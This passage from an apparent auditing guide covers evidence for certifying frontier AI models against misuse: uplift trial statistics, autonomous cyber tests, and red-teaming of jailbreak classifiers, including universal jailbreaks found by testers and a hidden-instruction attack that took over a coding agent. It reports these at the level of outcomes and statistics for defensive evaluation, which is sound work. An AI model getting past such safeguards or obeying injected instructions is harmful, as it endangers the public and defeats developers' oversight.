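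A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. When a trial is small or few people succeed, even a big effect will often fail this test. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. About 150 people were enough to detect a difference that large 90% of the time. But the tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% of the control group finished them. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling them would have raised completion to about 12%.

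For this reason, an auditor cannot treat "no significant difference" as evidence of low uplift. The upper end of the interval is a better guide. There, AI would multiply the control group's 6.6% completion rate by 2.62, so 173 of every 1,000 novices who tried would finish instead of 66. The auditor should use the extra 107 when estimating expected harm, unless better evidence rules it out. Even this figure may be too low, because the interval accounts only for chance variation, not for participants who used AI badly or for better models released since.

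Earlier trials had the same problem. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists two from 2024 that developers and commentators might still cite. The research institute RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some using AI models from 2023, and found no significant difference between the teams with AI and those without. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Both results are now only of historical interest because the models are obsolete.

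Small trials can also exaggerate uplift. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' performance by 2.53, in a trial with only eight to ten people in each group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory on a bacteria experiment. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

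Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should drop formal significance tests and instead describe in detail how AI helps or misleads people. Such descriptions can show a developer which requests to block, but a certificate requires evidence that uplift is below a limit, which descriptions cannot provide.

### A trial that can rule out a stated effect

The auditor should ask the developer for a trial designed to rule out a specific amount of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the trial detects no effect, they recommend testing whether the effect lies within bounds set in advance, though only the upper bound matters for a certificate.

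A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.645)² ÷ d²

Here p is the control group's success rate and d is the increase to rule out. The two values of 1.645 each allow a 5% chance of error. One error is to rule out an increase that is real, and the other is to fail to rule it out although the model adds nothing. With the Active Site control group's rate of 6.6%, the formula gives these sizes:

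| Increase to rule out | People in each group |
|---|---|
| From 6.6% to 11.6% | About 530 |
| From 6.6% to 13.2% (a doubling) | About 310 |
| From 6.6% to 16.6% | About 130 |

Ruling out a doubling would therefore take about four times as many people as Active Site recruited. METR, which helped run that trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, most of it fixed. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year.

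Trials with easier tasks need fewer participants. If 30% of the control group could complete a task, about 50 people in each group would be enough to rule out a doubling of that rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead prefer tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise the model has little room to help. But Active Site's core tasks were so hard that few people finished them even with AI. A pilot can identify moderately difficult tasks, and the auditor should check that these include the steps that usually stop attackers, because a trial of easy steps could show low uplift without testing the step that matters.

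Methodologists disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting a new claim that AI has an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues worry instead about overlooking a model that helps attackers. They warn against the Bonferroni correction, a common method that makes each test stricter when researchers run many of them.

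Both positions make sense once it is clear who has to prove what. A developer seeking a certificate claims that uplift is small, so the strict standard should apply to that claim. The auditor would compare the limit with the upper end of a 99% interval rather than a 95% one. This makes a certificate harder to get with a small trial, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

### Computer tasks and written plans

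Trials at a computer have found much more uplift than trials in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and programming exercises from eight sets of biology tasks. Most of the team came from Scale AI, which tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times its level without AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio.

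Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on most of these tests. On a long virology exercise, the AI group scored slightly lower than the control group. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help with finding information.

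An auditor should not use 89.6%, which could be the study's most quoted figure, as the failure rate of any developer's safeguards. It is the share of participants with AI who were said to have had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. The researchers used software to search the participants' free-text notes for signs of difficulty, rather than asking them, and counted everyone who mentioned none. The suggested questions for those notes did not bring up safeguards. The same analysis also found AI refusals in the notes of 22% of the control participants, although they had no access to AI. When the researchers gave the virology exercise directly to four models, two refused most or all of it.

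Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. One group wrote plans without an AI model and improved them with it on a second day. Another group worked only without the model, and another had it from the start. The researchers could therefore separate the model's help with creating a plan from its help with improving one.

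Uplift counted as material only if the model raised the same score in both comparisons. The rise had to be at least 10% of the scale and remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but this was not enough to count as material.

That rule suits a company that wants to be sure before it calls uplift real, but it is less suitable for a certifier, because an attacker who already has a poor plan may only need help improving it. Each extra condition also makes it easier to miss a real effect, and Gupta and colleagues do not report how large an effect their trial could have detected. Its results confirm uplift in one domain but do not show that there was little in the other three. The trial could also have overstated how much the model helped improve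 plans. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second day.

The graders also disagreed about the biological plans written with AI. Technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which is below their threshold of 4%, and so classed the plans as unreliable. The higher figure is above the threshold. The technical experts may well be right, because a plan with bad science fails however well the attacker avoids the police. But an auditor should see both figures and treat the disagreement as part of the uncertainty.

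Amazon then retrained the model to deal with the radiological problem and updated its content filters. It repeated the tests and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. An auditor would need to know how many people took part in the repeated tests, because a smaller trial would be more likely to miss any remaining uplift.

The gap between computer and laboratory results has several likely causes. Novices cannot easily tell when a model is wrong, and an experiment can fail because of mistakes that a multiple-choice test does not detect. In the Active Site trial, participants with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because models often gave wrong answers about the DNA task. Some skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy, are also easier to learn from a video than from text.

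Novices may not be getting all the help the models can give. On many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did with them. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use AI better, even if the models stay the same. For now, an auditor can use computer-based and written trials as evidence about planning and troubleshooting, but should not convert the scores into a probability that someone could carry out an attack.

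### Experts

If the claim covers trained biologists, trials with novices are not enough. Gupta and colleagues left out people with more training on the grounds that they could already plan an attack without AI. But a model that raised a specialist's chance of success from 20% to 30% would add more risk per person than one that tripled a novice's chance from 1% to 3%.

There appears to be no published laboratory trial that measures uplift for experts. METR explains that such trials are hard to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and work with dual-use methods needs closer oversight. It wants researchers to start piloting designs now.

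Developers have tested experts on written work instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April, reports two such trials. In one, participants wrote virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 and 5.6 for two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, participants planned a catastrophic attack, and no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

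These averages compare one AI model with another, so they don't show how much more Mythos Preview helps than the internet alone. Participants made more critical failures with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. Either the newer model was less helpful, or differences of about one failure can arise by chance. An auditor would need the group sizes and confidence intervals to tell which. A protocol with four critical failures could still be dangerous, because an expert with a laboratory might find and correct them by testing it.

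In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the conclusion but criticises the evidence, because the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no outside check.

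The review also questions an automated test in which the model and human specialists worked on an RNA design problem. It estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, because the model was limited to one million tokens, worth about $50. An auditor can check whether the budget limited the model's score by asking for scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test understates what an attacker with more money could get from the model.

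### Trials of superseded models

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. By METR's count, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received two of them partway through, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, more than fourteen months after the last participant left the laboratory.

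An old trial can still be useful, mostly as a warning. If it found high uplift, a more capable successor model probably gives at least as much, but a low result doesn't rule out much higher uplift from the successor. The control group's results stay relevant longer because they show what novices can do without AI, and auditors can use them to plan later trials.

METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests for each model in between. If a trial showed high uplift, the developer would tighten the safeguards on models already in use. This works only for models the developer hosts, since nobody can recall published weights. It also means accepting a few months of possibly higher risk, which the auditor would have to consider when deciding how long the certificate is valid.

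Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to forecast a new model's uplift and running another human trial when the forecast passes a set level. Researchers would need many more trials before they could trust such a forecast, because each benchmark in the formula adds another unknown weight to estimate. Many biology benchmarks are also no longer informative now that models outscore experts on them. Until forecasts improve, an auditor who receives a trial of an older model should ask for a smaller trial that compares the two models directly. If the developer refuses, the auditor should not treat the upper end of the old estimate as a ceiling on the new model's uplift.

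### When autonomous cyber tests can replace human trials

A model with the right software can carry out many cyberattacks by itself, so evaluators can measure its abilities without recruiting human participants. They test it in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. If the model completes an attack alone, a novice who can start the model could achieve at least as much, given the same access and budget and no safeguards. A failed attempt doesn't rule out the attack, because a skilled person might help the model past the point where it got stuck.

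One test of this kind is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Even the lower rate should worry a defender, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 20% success rate would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

The test conditions affect what an auditor can conclude. The model's safeguards should be off, as in a human trial. A real company with a security team would probably be harder to break into than a simulated network that nobody defends, or one where the evaluators give the model extra access at the start. The auditor should also ask whether any runs did not finish, and why. If the evaluators left out runs in which the model was failing, the true success rate is lower than the reported one.

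An autonomous test like this can replace a human trial with novices, because almost no novice could complete a 32-step attack with ordinary tools. Nearly all of the model's success therefore counts as uplift. The auditor should also check that a novice could afford the attack. If a successful run cost $500, for example, it would be well within the $30,000 budget in the claim about Model A. The auditor would still need evidence that the simulated network resembles the targets named in a cyber claim, and would need to account for defenders who notice the attack and respond.

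An experienced criminal group might have broken into the network without the model, so its uplift is the time and money it saves, or the number of extra targets it can attack. To measure this uplift, evaluators would have to run a human trial comparing how long skilled people take to break into the same network with and without the model.

The upper end of the interval matters here too. A model that fails all ten independent runs could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty cheaply by adding more runs, which they cannot do with a laboratory study of 153 people. They can also repeat the test for every new version of the model.

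Autonomous tests are much less informative when an attack depends on how people react. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and its score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Tests of phishing would have the same problem, because the attacker has to deceive an employee. To certify that its model adds little to phishing, a developer would need a trial in which real people consent to receive the messages.

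## Judging how much the red team covered

Uplift trials estimate what an attacker would gain from a model with its safeguards off. A red team then tries to get the same help with the safeguards on, to find out how much work the safeguards add. When the red team fails, the auditor has to decide whether the safeguards are strong or the red team didn't search hard enough for ways around them.

### What 198,000 attempts found

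In January 2026, Perez and Sharma reported that people had spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newest classifiers, in 198,000 attempts, without finding a universal jailbreak. CNAS cited the result as a sign that defences had improved. Participants in a paid programme had to find one strategy that would get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An AI grader passed each answer that scored at least half as many points as an unprotected model's answer.

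After 30 hours of work, one participant found a strategy that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, which Perez and Sharma classed as a high-risk vulnerability. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a subject. The participant's strategy meets that definition, so the headline claim that no participant found a universal jailbreak is true only if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight questions.

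A footnote about an earlier version of the system should worry an auditor more. Participants made 569,000 attempts on that version, nearly three times as many, and again found no jailbreak that got all eight questions answered. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. Perez and Sharma thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not report what those teams found in the final one.

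The attempts were probably also less varied than one would expect from their number. Participants made 198,000 in 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, so many must have been small variations on one idea or have come from software. Perez and Sharma counted only attempts by users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. The filter is sensible, but it could also exclude a skilled attacker who seldom triggered a refusal.

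### What coverage means

Coverage is the share of possible real-world attacks that the red team has tried. Nobody can calculate it as a percentage, because there is no complete list of those attacks. But an auditor can examine the choices that determine it, starting with which harmful requests the red team used.

Eight questions cannot represent every route to a weapon. Clymer and colleagues want specialists in the type of attack to choose requests that represent the main routes. If there are too many routes to cover, they suggest using tasks that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as ones that resemble harmless work. If testers can't get those past the safeguards, they would probably fail with the others too.

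The red team's requests must also test the kind of misuse that the claim covers. Anthropic puts fraud and scams outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so a bank could learn nothing about fraud from a test of those classifiers. The model must also be able to do the requested tasks, or failures caused by its lack of ability will look like effective safeguards. To test Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic chose tasks that weaker models could usually complete.

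The testers' skill, pay and time matter as much as their number. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison recounts that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months testing Anthropic's first classifiers, for rewards of up to $15,000. They averaged about 16 hours each. On one of the later systems that Perez and Sharma tested, the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. Many people working for 16 hours each may try the same obvious ideas and stop before they reach a difficult one.

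Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them large sums for success and excluding anyone with shares in the developer. For its latest campaigns, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that got fewer questions answered. These changes direct effort towards the most dangerous jailbreaks but give testers less reason to report narrow ones. If such a campaign turns up few narrow jailbreaks, that is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

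Testers should have at least as much access as attackers would. Criminals can write a model's standing instructions and get help from other AI models, and a competition that Anthropic ran with the security startup Gray Swan let participants do both, as long as the tested model did the main intellectual work.

The auditor also has to check which system the testers attacked. The public part of that competition had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, four days before Fable 5's launch, but they targeted Opus 4.8, an older model with similar safeguards. Those attempts are therefore indirect evidence about Fable 5, which was tested only in a private part of the competition. Even a test of the right model can miss faults in the surrounding software. Perez and Sharma found that bugs in the infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

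Finally, developers often switch off some safeguards for a test. If the system banned testers whenever it caught them, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts. Suspending bans is reasonable, but the auditor then needs separate evidence of how much the bans would have slowed an attacker.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of p that makes this 5% is the highest one still plausible at 95% confidence. For large n it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 198,000 failures:

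3 ÷ 198,000 ≈ 0.0015% per attempt

Even this low rate could produce many successes, because a popular service could face far more attempts than a red team makes. At a rate of 0.0015%, ten million attempts would produce about 150 successes. If the attack that answered most of the questions counts as a success, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the evidence is consistent with up to about 240.

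Perez and Sharma compare four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. The last column below adds a 95% interval for each rate, on the same assumption of independent attempts.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 |
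| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 |

The final version has the lowest rate, but all four intervals overlap. Even if it were no better than the first system, the red team would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability. An auditor could call the result encouraging, but could not use it to certify that the final version is stronger.

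### Why attackers do better than the formula suggests

Real attackers study each refusal, drop what fails and build on what nearly worked, so their attempts are not random or independent. If the 198,000 attempts were variations on 500 ideas, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the success rate per idea. Attackers with 1,000 new ideas could then expect up to six successes.

A test of Anthropic's coding agent shows how far off such a limit can be. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of whether hidden instructions in material the agent reads could take control of it. This differs from a jailbreak because the user is the victim, but the statistics are the same. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 runs are treated as independent, and 4%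 if only the 72 scenarios are. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. Neither limit applied to this attack because it was not among the scenarios tested.

Because attackers can copy a published jailbreak, the auditor also needs to know how soon someone will find the first universal one. With no success in 1,736 hours, the same formula implies that the discovery rate could be as high as one per 580 hours of work. If 1,000 people each spent an hour a week searching after launch, they could find one in the first week.

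Software engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the rule of thumb that a program that has run for some time without failing has, with no other evidence, only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By this rule, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak would give about even odds of another 1,736, and 1,000 part-time attackers would put in that many hours in less than two weeks.

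Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take a single computer about 114,000 years. They also considered running several independently written programs side by side, so that one could compensate for another's errors, but showing that such programs fail independently would take an equally impractical amount of testing. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards is also assuming that they fail independently, and has the same difficulty showing it.

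Reliability testing works only if the test conditions resemble real use. This puts AI auditors at a further disadvantage, because attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, whereas pilots do not search for the one combination of readings that would crash the aircraft. Testing can still support a modest claim, such as that a skilled team will usually need more than ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, but not that nobody will find one in a year.

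### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, and that 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the flaws known to the first. If it also found a third of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of 30:

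12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together the teams found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. The estimate depends heavily on how many flaws both teams found. If they had shared 2, the estimated total would be 60, with 40 still unseen, and if they had shared 6, it would be 20, with 4 unseen.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is seldom true. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of hidden flaws too low. The same happens if the teams learned from the same published jailbreaks. If one team consists of biologists and the other of programmers, they may find different flaws for that reason alone, and the estimate will be too high.

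The system must also stay the same while both teams work. The auditor should decide when two prompts exploit the same flaw, without knowing which team submitted each prompt. A hundred rewordings of one trick should count once.

With no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The method suits narrow jailbreaks better than universal ones, which are usually too rare for it. The auditor should treat the result as a warning about how much remains to be found. A low estimate is much weaker evidence, because easy flaws and shared knowledge both push the estimate down.

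### Developers' figures and outside tests

AISI's testers have often succeeded much faster than the participants in Anthropic's programme. CNAS reports that in April 2026 they found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's documentation, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some in only hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced the specific attacks and acted against them before release.

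AISI needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still trying to do so when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, an unusually specific prediction that outsiders can check.

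These times cannot be used to rank the products. AISI warned that its figures for Fable 5 did not measure the safeguards' relative strength, because the test was short and its staff had to adapt their methods to long tasks. Several things could explain the contrast with Anthropic's 1,736 hours. Anthropic's campaign was about weapons questions rather than hacking. Its total also combined the hours of many people, and a practised team with good tools may cover more in six hours than newcomers do in hundreds.

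AISI's figures for 2025 showed defences improving. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, who works at AISI, said the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated search reduces the skilled labour needed for each new jailbreak, so a defence that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 may take much less expert time now. An auditor should therefore record testers' computing power and software as well as their hours, and repeat old tests when better tools appear.

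Outside results also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, according to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). AISI therefore had no pre-release result for that version, and its findings on the previous version could not substitute for one.

### Evasion-cost curves

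Many safety reports give a pass rate, the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards stop. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures how often a system gives acceptable answers with and without publicly known jailbreaks, and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". The gap makes products easy to compare, but developers can train their systems on the same public jailbreaks.

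0DIN, a company that catalogues jailbreaks, found that 11 of the jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's launch. It calls this a minimum because its testing stopped when Anthropic suspended access. Such a count is not evidence about uncatalogued attacks, and it does not show how much harm each jailbreak makes possible.

A pass rate can also leave out what happens before a block. When Anthropic ran a set of exploit-writing tasks on Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99%. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, and the 99% doesn't measure how much useful work the model had done by then. The test also didn't include any attempts to evade the safeguards.

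Clymer and colleagues instead propose recording how long testers take to get past the safeguards. Each tester gets the same set of harmful requests, and the evaluators plot how many the tester has had answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. They score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give).

The table below compares two invented services to show why the whole curve matters. On the first, each of 50 requests needs its own jailbreak, which takes three hours to find. On the second, testers need 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and then get all 50 requests answered within an hour.

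| Time spent | Answered by the first service | Answered by the second service |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3 | 0 |
| 30 hours | 10 | 0 |
| 41 hours | 13 | 50 |
| 150 hours | 50 | 50 |

The second service is safer against people who give up after 30 hours but less safe against anyone more persistent. If someone publishes its universal jailbreak, the time the next attacker needs falls from 41 hours to about one. The auditor therefore needs separate curves for attackers who find their own jailbreaks and for those who copy published ones.

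Account bans add to the estimated time needed to evade the safeguards. In the method described by Clymer and colleagues, testers keep their accounts but learn when the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods testers cannot try, such as using stolen identities. If a jailbreak took 20 hours to develop and would have led to six bans, and each new account took five hours to get, the total would be 50 hours.

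Rapid repairs are harder to simulate. In the same example, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours in normal use, but during the test also updates them after every three answered requests. The reasoning is that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. But an attacker using an AI agent might gain a lot from a hundred answers a day, in which case the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

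The curves must include testers who failed. Perez and Sharma report that high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took 33 hours to find on average, but this average includes only successful searches, so it underestimates the time a typical attacker would need. It also overestimates the time until the first jailbreak appears, which depends on the fastest searcher. An auditor should report the fastest time, the spread, and the hours spent by testers who gave up.

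The curves are guesses beyond the longest time any red teamer spent. Clymer and colleagues therefore prefer testing that continues for months after launch. Converting the curves into expected harm is a separate step that depends on how long attackers are willing to persist.

### Bounties as evidence

A bounty programme pays outsiders for each jailbreak they report. It can continue testing after the red team has left, and it attracts people with methods the auditor's own team might never consider. When Anthropic introduced newer classifiers, it acknowledged that a bounty on its first ones had produced one universal jailbreak. At the end of June 2026, it announced another programme, this one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

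An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret. The task may be very difficult, or few skilled people may have tried because the pay was poor or the rules were restrictive. Someone who found a jailbreak may also have kept it or sold it elsewhere. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay, which gives the auditor a second indication of how scarce they are. If sellers ask $500 for a working jailbreak, an unclaimed bounty of $35,000 is not good evidence that jailbreaks are scarce.

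The reward also determines what people look for. Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, despite the competition with Gray Swan. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same and considered the jailbreak minor. The competition paid participants to complete whole attacks, so they had little reason to look for this kind of gap.

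Someone must also decide which claimed jailbreaks count. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product. Before issuing a certificate, the auditor should see every rejected claim and regrade a sample.

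### Overfitting and flattering tests

A developer can improve its test results without improving its safeguards, most simply by training the classifiers on the red team's prompts and then testing them on the same prompts. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer to use those prompts only for repairs it would also make in normal service. Holding back a random selection of prompts for testing is not enough, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. For one of their tests, Perez and Sharma used about 7,000 exchanges from people whose work was not in the training data.

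Overfitting can also happen in less obvious ways. Perez and Sharma combined two detectors and chose the weight of each using the test data, which makes the combination look better than it is. The effect was probably small, because equal weights worked almost as well for the best combination, but it could be large when there are many settings to choose from.

The same caution applies to repairs. Anthropic's repair for the technique that Amazon had reported blocked it in over 99% of cases, but a modified version might still have worked. The auditor should have people who have not seen the repair develop modified versions, and should keep their prompts from the developer until the test is over.

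Developers can also choose which tests to report. A developer that runs five campaigns and publishes the best, or stops as soon as two weeks pass without a successful attack, will usually have a good result to report. As with uplift trials, the remedy is to register each campaign in advance, including its length, testers and definition of success. When a tester succeeds and the developer changes the safeguards, the count of failed attacks has to start again. The earlier attacks were on a different system, so their failure is useful evidence only to the extent that the auditor can show the change did not weaken anything else.

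### What a coverage statement should disclose

AISI recommends that developers document their evidence, show it to third parties and consider publishing a redacted version. The prompts that worked should stay confidential, but readers need enough detail to judge how hard the testers looked and what they left out. A coverage statement for Model A might read:

> From 5 October to 27 November 2026, 30 testers spent 2,400 logged hours attacking Model A, version 3, through the public app and the API. Twelve had previously broken another leading developer's safeguards. The other eighteen had biology degrees but no such experience. All earned a daily fee plus up to $50,000 for success, and could use any AI tool on sale to the public. They tried to get the model to answer 60 requests about biological attacks, 40 of which the developer had never seen. The auditor graded the answers. The safeguards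 had the same settings as for customers, except that the auditor suspended account bans and added five hours for each ban the system would have imposed. Two testers got more than 45 requests answered, after 70 and 110 hours. Nine got between one and twelve answered, and nineteen got none. The developer then retrained its classifiers to block both of these broad attacks. The auditor tested the new version for 200 hours and found no broad attack. Nobody tested languages other than English.

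A reader can use the statement to question whether the repair worked. Two broad attacks in 2,400 hours is one per 1,200 hours. Even if the new version were no better than the old one, 200 hours of testing would have had about an 85% chance of finding no broad attacks.

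## Combining the evidence and testing the safety case

To compare the risk with the limit L, the auditor needs an estimate of expected deaths a year. Neither an uplift trial nor a red-team test gives one, so Clymer and colleagues calculate it with what they call an uplift model. The developer then writes a safety case stating everything else that must be true for the estimate to be right, and the auditor looks for false claims in it.

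### The uplift model

Experts on the type of attack first estimate the number of attempts each year (a) and the average damage from a successful one (D). They also estimate f(t), the distribution of attempts by how long the attacker persists, because some attackers give up after three weeks and others carry on for a year.

Next, the experts draw two curves. N(t) is the chance of success after t days of work without the AI model, using only baseline tools. U(t) is the chance of success after t days with the unprotected model, and the experts estimate it from uplift trials and other tests of the model's abilities.

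The red team's results show how long the safeguards delay an attacker. Suppose an attacker would send the unprotected model Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. With the safeguards on, the same requests take E(r) days longer. The chance of success with the safeguarded model, S(t), follows from this:

S(r/Q + E(r)) = U(r/Q)

If an attacker would have a 1% chance of success after 10 days of work with the unprotected model, and the safeguards add 30 days, the attacker needs 40 days to reach the same chance. An attacker who gives up sooner never reaches it, so safeguards that only delay an attack can still prevent harm.

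To get the yearly risk, the developer averages each curve over the time attackers spend and multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage:

risk without AI = a × D × ∫ N(t) f(t) dt

risk with the safeguarded model = a × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

added risk = risk with the safeguarded model − risk without AI

The formula for the risk without AI corrects a misprint in Clymer and colleagues' equation, which has U(t), the curve for the unprotected model, where their definition requires N(t). A developer who copied their equation would subtract the risk of the unprotected model from the risk of the safeguarded one. The result could never be above zero, so every model would pass.

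### A worked example

Suppose that 25 people a year attempt a biological attack, that each works on it for 40 days, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Each day's work adds 0.001% to the chance of success without AI, and 0.005% with the unprotected model. These numbers are invented. A 40-day attempt then has a 0.04% chance of success without AI and a 0.2% chance with the unprotected model:

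without AI: 25 × 0.04% × 1,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

with the unprotected model: 25 × 0.2% × 1,000 = 50 expected deaths a year

Now suppose that the safeguards cost an attacker three days of evasion for each day of help from the model. Of the 40 days, 30 go on evasion and 10 remain for assisted work. The chance of success is 0.05%, and the expected deaths are 12.5 a year, so the model adds 2.5. If somebody finds an easier jailbreak and evasion falls to one day per assisted day, the attacker gets 20 days of assisted work. The expected deaths rise to 25, and the model adds 15. With e days of evasion per assisted day, the general formula is:

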